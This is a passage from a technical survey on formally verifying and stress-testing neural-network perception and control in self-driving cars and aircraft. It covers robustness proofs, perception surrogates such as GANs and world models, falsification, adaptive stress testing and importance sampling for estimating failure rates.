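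According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), engineers use neural networks for tasks like reading camera images because training doesn't require an explicit specification. A verifier would therefore have no complete statement to prove, however fast it ran.

Engineers can train a second network to supply the definition. Suppose they want to prove that certain outputs never occur when the road bends strongly to the right. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) trains a small network to recognise that condition from values near the output of the main network. A verifier can process the result, but the proof covers only the bends that the small network recognises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that its own guarantee is likewise only as good as the network inside the specification.

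### What local robustness leaves out

Most proofs about image networks establish local robustness, which means that the network still gives a recorded image the correct label when each pixel changes by up to ε. Such a proof requires only the image and its label, so it avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

A robust answer is stable but can still be wrong. If a network classifies the white side of a lorry as sky, a robustness proof at that image shows that the network makes the same mistake on all the near copies. Robustness at recorded images also gives no information about an object that appears in none of them.

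A larger ε doesn't extend the proof to fog or darkness. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nightfall might take a patch of road from 0.7 to 0.1, so ε would have to be at least 0.6. But a plain grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every possible image, including a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road. No network that tells these two pictures apart can be robust at both with ε = 0.5, however well it works at night, because it would have to give the grey image two different answers. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) gives the general reason: a set of all images within ε of a given picture, if large enough to contain a night image, also contains images that no camera can form.

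If a camera turns slightly and a white lane marking shifts by one pixel across dark asphalt, a pixel that showed asphalt may jump from 0.1 to 0.9. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) note in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so a limit on how much each pixel may change would be too loose to prove anything useful if it were wide enough to allow for the new angle.

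### Moving cameras, fog and night

Semantic robustness sets a limit on the physical cause of a change in the image, rather than on the change in each pixel. A single number may be enough to describe a cause that alters every pixel.

The MetaRoom benchmark from the verification competition does this for camera movement. Kaulen and colleagues explain that its designers recorded indoor scenes as dense three-dimensional point clouds, then computed the image a camera would see from each position. Each image has 32 × 56 pixels in three colours, or 5,376 values, but each problem varies only one number, which is how far the camera has shifted or turned. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) allows much larger movements than MetaRoom, with rotations of up to 1 degree and shifts of up to 1 mm in each direction. But its method samples camera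 positions at random, and its guarantee is probabilistic.

Weather is harder to reduce to a number than the worst-case pixel changes that most robustness proofs address, and it matters more in practice. *Lost in Fog* (2026) argues that rain, fog and glare occur in routine driving, while attacks computed from a network's gradients remain largely academic. The paper tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model with artificial fog, noise and extreme lighting. In heavy fog, the average error in the model's predicted path rose from 2.00 m to 2.09 m. Such tests cover only the fog strengths tried.

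Ghalan and colleagues set out to prove something about every strength. For each camera position on a simulated road, they rendered one clear image and one foggy image, then defined everything between the two as a blend:

image(k) = clear + k × (foggy − clear), for k between 0 and 1

They did the same for night and low sun. The verifier handles one unknown number, k, instead of thousands of separate pixels. They applied the method to four small networks that steer directly from camera images, and bounded how far the steering could drift over the whole range of k. One calculation covered 133 camera positions and took minutes on one GPU. Testing ten values of k at each position, in every combination, would take 10¹³³ runs.

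A network passed a check made only at the captured conditions, even though its worst steering error occurred at an intermediate strength.

Ghalan and colleagues first tried a textbook formula for fog. It matched the simulator's fog reasonably well, with an R² of 0.85 over the road area, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A disturbance model can therefore look right to a person and still be unsuitable for a proof. They conclude that the disturbance model limits such proofs more than the solver does.

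Their blend only approximates thinner fog, too. In the textbook formula, fog replaces a fraction 1 − e^(−βd) of the light from an object at distance d, where β is the fog's density. Halving the density roughly halves the effect on nearby objects but leaves very distant ones almost as hidden as before, whereas setting k to 0.5 halves the effect at every distance. The proof covers every blend, but it may not cover exactly the images that thinner fog would produce.

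They also had to convert a steering error into a lane departure. A constant steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves a car sideways by about

v²T²Δδ / (2L)

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. At 20 miles per hour, with 0.67 m to spare on each side, they allow a steering error of 0.84 degrees. This implies that an error lasts about 1.9 seconds. They fitted that duration to simulated drives on one of the two roads, so the step from a proved steering bound to a safe lap is an estimate and not part of the proof.

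In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) use a broader set, made up of all weighted averages of a starting image and several altered versions of it. They verify networks that locate landmarks on a parked aircraft, and limit the landmarks' errors jointly instead of one at a time. Averaging suits gradual changes of light but not movement, because the average of two pictures of a lorry in different places shows two half-transparent lorries.

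All of these methods start from particular scenes, whereas a moving car's camera delivers a new image at every position.

### Putting a model of the camera inside the proof

*CAMUS* (2019), an early proposal for verifying perception, makes the simulator part of the property to be verified. The simulator's settings for a pedestrian define what a pedestrian is, at least in that simulator. Engineers could then ask whether the network avoids every pedestrian the simulator can draw. However, someone would first have to describe the simulator's drawing procedures in a form a verifier can process, which *CAMUS* left for later work.

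Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way round this by training a neural network to draw the images. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) A model that replaces the camera in a proof is called a perception surrogate. The method has four steps:

1. Collect many camera images, each with the state in which the camera took it.
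2. Train a generator g(x, z) to draw an image from the state x and a few extra numbers z, called latents. The latents stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as the light.
3. Join the generator to the perception network, the controller and the equations of motion.
4. Choose a range for z, and verify the joined system with the reachability tools that already work for controllers without cameras.

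In the notation of the last section, the closed loop becomes

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(g(xₜ, zₜ)))

where π now includes both the perception network and the controller. The images are still there, but only as intermediate values inside one large network. The inputs are a few numbers with clear ranges, so there is at last a complete statement to prove: the system stays safe from every starting state, for every z in the range. This also works for end-to-end networks, because it doesn't require a boundary between perception and planning.

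### An aircraft on a runway

Katz and colleagues verified a network that steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres per second, using images from a camera on the wing. The state consists of the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The network estimates both from the image, and a rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

They collected 10,000 images of a 200 m stretch of runway in a flight simulator and reduced each one to 8 × 16 grayscale pixels. Their generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the verification tools could not handle the original. Two of its inputs described the aircraft's state, and two latents covered differences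 between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line was visible. The verifier therefore had to handle four input numbers instead of 128 pixels.

They divided the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, bounded the steering in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. The proof shows that if the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees, it stays on the runway, reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds, and remains in that region.

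The range of z was a matter of judgement. Images at the edges of the original range, −1 to 1, often had visible flaws, so the researchers narrowed it to −0.8 to 0.8. This was sensible, since a proof about badly drawn runways is of no use, but it also changed the set of images the proof covers.

To check that the set was large enough, the researchers used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. This measures how well the generator covers the sampled images, but it can't measure coverage of weather or times of day missing from the sample, which they left for future work.

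### Emergency braking

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the method to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. The state consists of the distance, from 0 to 60 m, and the speed, from 0 to 30 m/s, and is covered by a grid of 100 × 100 cells.

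The earlier method loses precision because it leaves out the link between state and action, like the simple tool in the lane example, and because it rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues kept the link by joining the equations of motion to the network, and they rounded less often by chaining two or three steps into one larger network. On the taxiing problem, these changes shrank the region where the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240.

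Rounding matters much more for the car. In one cell, the car is about 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. It moves at most 1.5 cm in one step of 0.05 seconds, but this can take it just into the next cell, which is 60 cm wide. The tool then has to treat that whole cell as reachable. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the calculation has moved an almost stationary car to the obstacle. Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time. They proved 384 cells safe by analysing two steps together, and 2,669 with three. Simulations found failures in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868, or almost 39%, undecided.

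They then made the controller act less often, which made it slightly worse but much easier to verify. At 10 decisions a second, the number of failing cells rose by 1.7%, but only 7.4% of all cells stayed undecided. At five, the number of failing cells was 4.4% above the original, and 3.5% of all cells stayed undecided.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled the rest of the original problem with the same GAN. The procedure first simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for failures. It then follows the reachable set forwards, splits cells where the bounds are too loose, and works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. The backward analysis proved 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, more than all the other steps together.

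| Grayscale braking problem, 10,000 cells | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

The verification took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on one high-end processor. About 1,030 of those hours went to the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided, all but one of which proved to be safe.

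Over 90% of the failing cells would fail with any controller. Full braking slows this car by 7.9 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/15.9 metres to stop from speed v. Each of these cells contains states that are already closer to the obstacle than that, and a cell counts as failing if a single state in it fails.

### Colour images and attention

For colour images, Cai and colleagues had used a larger GAN and a perception network with attention, as in transformers. They analysed this system only at 10 decisions a second, where 7.8% of cells stayed undecided after about 3,600 GPU-hours. When Akinwande and colleagues tried 20 decisions a second, the problem didn't fit in their GPU's memory.

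They therefore replaced the GAN with what they call a stochastic world model. Its latents are physical quantities, and the only one in the braking problem is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. Because these latents have a definite meaning, unlike a GAN's, an engineer can tell which conditions the proof covers. The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN, and it reproduced new simulator images more accurately.

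With this surrogate they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, using 550 GPU-hours. Another 1,825 cells are undecided, 1,822 of them because the procedure has not reached them yet. They estimate that the whole problem will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

To get this far, they also swapped the attention network for a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They compared three perception networks by running each for about 10 GPU-hours, starting from the same block of cells:

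| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The attention network yielded fewer than half as many proofs as a network of similar size and accuracy. The largest network estimated distance more than twice as accurately as the others but took about an hour per cell to verify. Choosing the network that is easiest to verify would mean using the least accurate of the three in the car.

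### The gap between the surrogate and the camera

These proofs hold for the surrogate system, not for a car with a camera. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They trained and tested their world model on images from a driving simulator, so applying the proofs to a real car requires two unproved assumptions, that the surrogate matches the simulator and that the simulator matches the road.

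The colour world model reproduces the simulator's images only roughly. On new images, its typical error was 0.118 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 of the usual 256 steps. The image classifiers discussed earlier often failed robustness checks that allowed changes of only two to eight steps. The braking network is different and may tolerate the world model's errors well, but the safety proof doesn't establish that it does.

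A verifier could allow for such errors if engineers knew how large they could be. Suppose every image the real camera can deliver lies within a distance r of some image the surrogate can generate for the same state. The verifier could then add a margin of r around every generated image, and the proof would carry over to the camera. But nobody can describe the full set of images the camera can deliver, so nobody can guarantee that they all lie within r. Engineers can only compare the surrogate with samples of real images, so the evidence for this assumption is statistical, however rigorous the rest of the proof is.

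The colour proof is also limited to a stopped vehicle in one simulated town, with the sun at different heights. Extending it to fog, a wet road or a pedestrian would require new training images and probably more latents, which make verification slower.

A failure found with a surrogate is easier to use than a proof of safety, because engineers can set up the same state in the full simulator or on a test track and see whether the car fails. Akinwande and colleagues cite research on robots in which failures found in world models carried over to real systems. Engineers have no comparable check for a cell proved safe, because a few successful runs from that cell would not cover the images that the surrogate never generates.

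### Surrogates with no latents

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latents by using a world model that generates exactly one image for each state. They argue that because a GAN's latents have no physical meaning, engineers set wide ranges for them, and the verifier then has to consider many images that the camera would never produce.

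The comparison between the two kinds of surrogate covered a braking car and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For each set of starting states, a verifier calculated a range for the margin by which the system meets or misses its requirement. The deterministic model made these ranges between 1.9 and 69 times narrower, and it was closer to the simulated camera on every problem.

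Part of this gain comes from covering a narrower range of conditions. A model with one image per state assumes that the light, weather and background never change, and the researchers acknowledge that it may struggle with cluttered scenes or large changes in lighting. A proof based on such a model therefore suits a robot in a closed, evenly lit hall better than a car.

Their training method also rewards the surrogate for producing images that lead the controller to the same action as the real ones. This makes the surrogate more accurate where accuracy affects driving, but it also ties the surrogate to one controller, so engineers would need to check or retrain it whenever they retrained the controller. Akinwande and colleagues never adjust their model to the controller.

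Even without latents, images are still the main source of loose bounds. Geng and colleagues traced 67% to 78% of the excess width of their reachable sets to the image generator and controller, and the rest to the equations of motion. In their braking problem, the car starts 6 to 8 m from the obstacle at 6 to 6.4 m/s, and two properties of the brakes also vary. After 800 seconds of computing, 56% of this small set of conditions was still undecided.

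### Geometric models

Estornell and colleagues compute the image from geometry rather than with a trained generator, because a proof about a generator may miss images that the real system produces. An engineer divides the scene into known parts, such as the cart and the pole, and gives each part a picture and a formula for how it moves with the state. The method bounds the pixels of each part over a range of positions and angles, then combines these into bounds on the whole image. A verifier carries the image bounds through the controller and the equations of motion.

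The bounds are sound, so they include every possible image if the formulas describe the scene correctly. The method produced useful reachable sets several steps ahead in three simulated exercises, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Bounding one image of that size took 4 to 26 seconds, and larger images tended to give looser results.

The condition about the formulas is easy to meet in a simulator that draws two rods on a plain background, but much harder on a street, where nobody can list the parts of the scene in advance or say how a cyclist's coat will look in the rain. Estornell and colleagues say real-world use would need further guarantees to connect the simulation with reality.

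| Model of the camera | What can vary in a given state | What the proof assumes about the real camera |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | Latents with no definite meaning | The GAN can draw every image that matters within the chosen range |
| Stochastic world model | Named conditions, such as the height of the sun | Nothing else changes the picture, and the model draws it accurately |
| Deterministic world model | Nothing | The state alone determines the image, and the model draws it accurately |
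| Geometric model | Nothing in these experiments | The scene consists of known parts that look and move as the formulas describe |

The geometric assumption is the easiest to check, because an engineer can inspect the list of parts and measure how they move. It is most plausible where people control what the camera sees, as with painted runway markings or a docking target of known shape. For open roads, engineers have to choose between a learned surrogate of uncertain accuracy and a proof that assumes a limit on the perception network's error instead of modeling the camera.

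## How can tests find failures without looking inside?

A tester who treats the camera-equipped braking car as a black box doesn't need a formula for its images. A simulator draws the road, the car responds, and the tester records whether it stopped in time. But each run tests only one sequence of disturbances, so the tester has to choose the sequences well.

### Three tasks on one braking car

The braking car from the first section approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. It brakes when it estimates that the obstacle is 40 m away, and it needs 35 m to stop. Suppose the estimate is too long by e metres, where e is constant during each approach but varies between approaches. The car then stops 5 − e metres short of the obstacle, and crashes if e is more than 5. Suppose also that e follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.05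 m.

Falsification means finding any error above 5 m, such as one of 12 m. The most likely failure is an error just above 5 m, because larger errors are rarer. The failure probability is the share of approaches with an error above 5 m, about one in a million.

In this example, a formula gives all three answers. A real tester doesn't know where the failures begin and has to vary hundreds of disturbances instead of one.

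### Turning a safety rule into a number

Pass-or-fail results give a search very little guidance. A million random approaches would produce about one crash, and the rest would be identical passes. Testers therefore score each run by how close it came to failing.

Signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities, provides such a score, called robustness, for any property written in it. Robustness is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if the run violates it. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, "and" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. For the car, the robustness of the rule that the gap must always stay positive is the smallest gap during the run.

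The aviation rule from the first section forbids two aircraft to be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. In other words, at least one of the two separations must always be large enough. If dₕ is the horizontal separation and dᵥ the vertical one, the robustness is

ρ = min over time of max(dₕ − 500, dᵥ − 100)

Here is a made-up encounter at four moments, in feet:

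| Moment | dₕ | dᵥ | dₕ − 500 | dᵥ − 100 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 50 | 1,500 | −50 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 600 | 80 | 100 | −20 | 100 |
| 3 | 450 | 130 | −50 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 300 | 110 | −200 | 10 | 10 |

The lowest value in the last column is 10, so the encounter passes with a margin of 10 feet. If the vertical separation at the last moment were 20 feet smaller, the score would be −10 and the run would be a counterexample.

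Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate this score. In the table, moment 2 looks safer than moment 3 because it scores 100 and moment 3 scores 30. Dividing each margin by its own limit changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.3, which reverses the order. Scaling changes where a search goes next, but not which runs count as failures.

### Searching for the lowest score

Once every run has a score, falsification means searching for the disturbance sequence x that minimises it. Simulated annealing changes x slightly at random and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ), where β sets how strict the search is. Accepting some worse runs helps the search escape local minima. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of sequences, combine those with the lowest scores and alter the results at random. Bayesian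 optimisation fits a fast statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one, which suits slow simulators.

These methods need only the score of each run, so they work even when the simulator exposes nothing else. Their weakness is that they may have to search a huge number of possible sequences. Five options at each of 50 steps give about 10³⁵ sequences.

Adaptive stress testing instead builds the sequence step by step. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program that controls the disturbances and is rewarded when the system under test fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) aims to find the most likely failure, not just any failure.

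In the version that Sitorus and colleagues describe, the reward has three parts:

- a fixed reward of zero or more if the run ends in failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if the run ends without one
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability at every other step

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total reward. For three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, the logarithms add up to −6.9. For two with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.0001, they add up to −10.6. The first sequence is 40 times as likely, so its reward is higher.

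Lee and colleagues were on the team that validated ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They tested prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator combined models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and was too complicated to control variable by variable, so the testing program chose only the seeds of the random number generators.

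A seed fixes the random numbers that follow, so the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter. This allowed the researchers to use Monte Carlo tree search, with each branch of the tree representing a choice of seed. The program tries a branch, completes the run at random, and in later runs more often chooses branches that produced high rewards. It can return to any point in the tree by replaying the seeds that led there, without reading the simulator's state.

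The team gave its findings to the ACAS X developers to guide their work and help them assess risk. The team also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system ACAS X was due to replace, and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Random testing is particularly poor at finding these encounters, because one system must fail, which is rare, while the other succeeds.

The search gives engineers specific encounters to study, but it doesn't estimate the collision rate. The "most likely" failure is just the most likely one found, because tree search is guaranteed to find the optimum only with unlimited runs.

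Sitorus and colleagues trained a program to steer two ships into the path of a third, which had a collision-avoidance system. The program could give each attacking ship up to five new waypoints, and each change of direction was limited to 30 degrees to prevent wild turns. The researchers compared three learning algorithms on 100 traffic cases and trained each one five times. A training run usually took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

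On average, the three algorithms caused a collision in 66.8%, 65.2% and 51.8% of the cases. The best one remembers earlier observations, which should help when the simulator hides part of its state. But its 1.6-point lead over the same algorithm without memory is smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers also trained and scored the programs on the same 100 cases, so the results do not measure how well the programs would do in new traffic.

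In some cases a collision was impossible because the attacking ships were too slow or too far away. The collision rate therefore depends on the traffic and the attacker as well as on the system under test. When the researchers changed the avoidance system to turn left instead of right, the rate for one trained attacking program fell from 68% to 19%. After the program was trained further against both versions, the rate rose to 55%. A tester who stopped at 19% might have concluded that turning left was much safer, when the program had not yet learned to attack the left-turning version.

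### Estimating how often failures happen

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability P is to draw N disturbance sequences from p(x), run them all and count the share that fail. The relative standard error, which is the typical error as a share of the true value, is about

1 / √(N × P)

An error of 10% therefore requires N × P = 100, or about 100 failures. If P is one in a million, that means 100 million runs, which would take more than three years at one second per run.

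Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing the sequences from another distribution, q(x), that produces more failures. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much rarer it is under p than under q:

estimate of P = (1/N) × Σ 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ} × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

For the braking car, let q be the same bell curve centred on an error of 5 m instead of 0. About half of the runs now fail. A failure at 5 m has a weight of 0.000012, and one at 6 m has a weight of 0.00000013, because a 6 m error is much rarer in real driving. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% now takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

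The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their real likelihood, so a single run would be enough to find P. But the formula for this q contains P, so in practice an algorithm has to learn a good q from the failures it discovers.

A poor choice of q can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Corso and colleagues state that q must be able to produce every failure that p can. Even then, the estimate can be wrong if q produces some of those failures too rarely for them to appear in the runs. Suppose the car also fails in low sun, on one approach in 100,000, and q almost never generates low sun. The 540 runs would probably still give an estimate of one in a million, with a small standard error, when the true figure is eleven in a million.

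### A runway detector

Moss and colleagues applied these ideas to the runway detector described in the first section. In each round, they fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose three new landing approaches to test. One explored conditions where the model was uncertain, one refined the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one came from the region where failures seemed likely.

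After 333 rounds, or 999 simulated images, they had found 571 failures, while random sampling would have found about six. They estimated the failure probability at 0.0058, or about one image in 170. A failure here means the network missed the runway in one image, which is much less serious than a crash.

Using all three choices together matters. On a test problem with two separate failure regions, 90 runs using all three gave an estimate within 4% of the true probability on average, while boundary refinement alone gave an error of 94%.

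The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, and the estimate relies on two models. The first is the fitted model, whose predictions of success or failure at each point of a 500 × 500 grid were used to calculate the final figure. The second is the assumed distribution of approaches, in which the angle has a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. About one approach in 740 is then steeper than 4.5 degrees, but with a standard deviation of 0.6 it would be one in 160. Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the chosen distribution and recommend learning it from flight data.

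### Accelerated driving tests

Traffic is harder because many vehicles act over many steps. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published by Feng, Sun and colleagues in Nature in 2023, addresses this with a simulator in which the surrounding cars normally behave as in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a trained network makes one of them do something dangerous with a known probability, so importance sampling can correct for the extra danger.

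Such a network is difficult to train because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues discarded the moments with no realistic chance of a crash, which made up 99.3% of the data. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data did not.

In each test of the basic experiment, a simulated automated car drove 400 m along a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.6 out of ten million tests in ordinary traffic and about 3.2 out of a thousand in the dangerous traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, as did the rates for each type of crash.

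| Tests needed for a margin of error of 30% | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |

On the highway, crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of tests fell only by a factor of about 2,100. This is because some crashes in the accelerated tests are weighted much more heavily than others, so each crash adds less information on average. The ordinary tests would include about 30 crashes, and the accelerated ones about 290.

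Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln car on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. The car ran Autoware, a modular open-source driving system. A physical camera can't detect a simulated vehicle, so unless engineers also add the vehicle to the sensor data, such a test examines how the car plans but not how well it detects other vehicles.

Since then, companies such as Tesla have moved to end-to-end networks. The sampling mathematics still applies, because it doesn't depend on the software in the car. But the simulator now has to produce realistic images as well as traffic.

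### Tests that a good driver could pass

A crash in a test is weak evidence of a flaw in the driving system if no driver could have avoided it. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) used CCTest, a method that generates only situations with a safe way out.

CCTest concentrates on places where routes conflict, such as junctions and merging lanes. It assumes the worst permitted behaviour from other cars, with the car that has priority arriving at the speed limit and the car ahead stationary. It then calculates from measured braking and acceleration whether the tested car can still stop before the conflict zone or cross it in time. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 m to stop. If the test starts 7 m before the junction, the car can stop by braking at once, so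 a collision is the autopilot's fault.

The researchers tested four open end-to-end systems (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) in the CARLA driving simulator. All four had safety problems, including accidents, traffic violations, unintended route changes and driving off the road. The results also differed markedly from those of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores long drives. The benchmark doesn't separate avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones, and was less effective at exposing hazards in critical situations.

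These research systems were tested in a single simulator, so their failures are not evidence about any car on sale. The method can still be used on those cars, because it requires knowing how a car brakes and accelerates but nothing about its software.

A test can also be too easy. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that reaches a green light without having to change its speed. A car that ignored traffic lights would also pass this test.

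### Learning a model from the outside

Black-box checking combines testing with a formal method. It suits systems that take a limited set of inputs and move between a finite number of states, such as communication protocols and machine controllers. It repeats four steps:

1. A learning program sends sequences of inputs to the system and builds a state diagram that reproduces the outputs.
2. A model checker, which examines every path through a diagram, looks for one that violates the safety property.
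3. If it finds one, the tester runs that path on the real system. If the system behaves as the diagram predicts, the tester has found a real violation. If not, the diagram is wrong and the learning program corrects it.
4. If the diagram contains no violation, further tests look for differences between the diagram and the system. If they find none, the procedure stops.

*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the method on 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers, with 310 known violations in total. Where a complete diagram could be learned, black-box checking needed on average 3% of the queries that learning the whole diagram first would have taken. In one system with 3,966 states, diagrams with about 14 states were enough to reveal five violations.

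The hardest problems came from the 2019 RERS challenge, a competition for verification tools, and were based on controllers from the chip-machine maker ASML. Pellen and colleagues report that the method found 96% of the violations in this set. That figure seems to combine 50 runs with different random seeds. Their average implies that a single run finds about 150 of the 182 violations, or 82%. The properties were generated automatically, so they may differ from those an engineer would write.

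The method saves far fewer queries when there is no failure to find. On systems that satisfied at least one property, completing the procedure took on average 92% of the queries needed to learn the full diagram. The experiments also took six days on simulated copies of the systems, and the researchers estimate that they would have taken decades on the real ones.

A camera network has far too many possible inputs for a diagram of this kind. Black-box checking is more useful for the ordinary logic around the network, such as the rules for handing control back to a driver.

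### What agnostic methods still require

All these methods require a system that runs, so they can't assess a design that exists only on paper. They also differ in what they require from the simulator:

| Method | What the tester must be able to do | Probabilities of disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | Run a chosen sequence and read its score | Not needed to find a failure |
| Path planning, which grows a tree of states towards a failure | Read the environment's state and return to earlier states | Not needed to find a failure |
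| Reinforcement learning | Reset the simulator, step it forward and usually read the environment's state | Needed for the most likely failure |
| Adaptive stress testing with seeds | Set the seeds and read each step's probability, the miss distance and whether the run failed | Needed |
| Importance sampling | Run a chosen sequence and see whether it fails | Needed |
| Black-box checking | Reset the system and get the same outputs from the same inputs | Not needed |

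The most demanding assumption is that the simulator is accurate. A search for failures can tolerate some inaccuracy, since engineers can check each failure on a test track. But a search for low scores may lead to the simulator's faults. If a rendering error makes a lorry transparent at one angle of the sun, the search will find that angle. Inaccuracy is a bigger problem for an estimate of failure probability, since the simulator must be accurate wherever failures might occur, including places where it wrongly shows a success.

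Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the safe simulated approaches and comparing the results. Agreement would be encouraging, but the simulator could still be wrong about the dangerous approaches, which matter most to the estimate.

### Why finding no failure is not a proof

A search that finds no failures may have missed the places where they occur. Suppose a test has ten disturbances and a tester divides the range of each into ten parts. That gives ten billion combinations, and a million runs can reach at most one in 10,000 of them. Coverage measures such as dispersion, the size of the largest untested gap, show how much space remains untested but not whether the system is safe there.

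Testers usually fill these gaps by assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes. Li and colleagues examined two forms of this assumption in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. One is that a car that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions of it. The other is that a car that completes a manoeuvre could also complete it starting from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not satisfy these assumptions. For such a system, passing the hardest case gives no assurance about the easier ones.

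Black-box checking has the same limitation. When it stops without finding a violation, the learned diagram may still be missing states. Pellen and colleagues note that certainty would require strong and usually unrealistic assumptions, such as a known maximum number of states. A long series of passed tests can support a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, but it doesn't prove that the system has no failures.

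### Using gradients where they are available

Engineers with access to the internals can often search faster. Suppose a run has 50 steps with ten disturbances each, or 500 numbers. To learn how a small change in each number affects the score, a black-box tester needs 501 runs, one as a baseline and one for each change. If the system and the simulator are both differentiable, meaning a program can calculate these effects from their equations, the program can find all 500 with roughly as much computation as a few runs. This helps explain why the gradient-based method of Delecki and colleagues, described in the first section, needed fewer samples than the black-box methods it was compared with.

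Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, so a search that follows them can end at a near miss without finding a failure elsewhere. They also give little guidance where the outcome changes abruptly, as when a detector stops registering a pedestrian. Many simulators can't provide gradients.

The two approaches therefore work well together. Engineers can use random or learned search to find promising regions, follow gradients to the nearest failure, and then run the complete system as a black box to confirm it. They can also use the failures to design q for importance sampling. The weights p(x)/q(x) correct for the choice of q, however engineers made it, provided that q gives every possible failure a reasonable chance of appearing.

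## How much safety can tests from the outside demonstrate?

If tests are a fair sample of real use, a record without failures puts an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail. A tester can calculate that limit from the number of tests alone, without knowing anything about the system's internals.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

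(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

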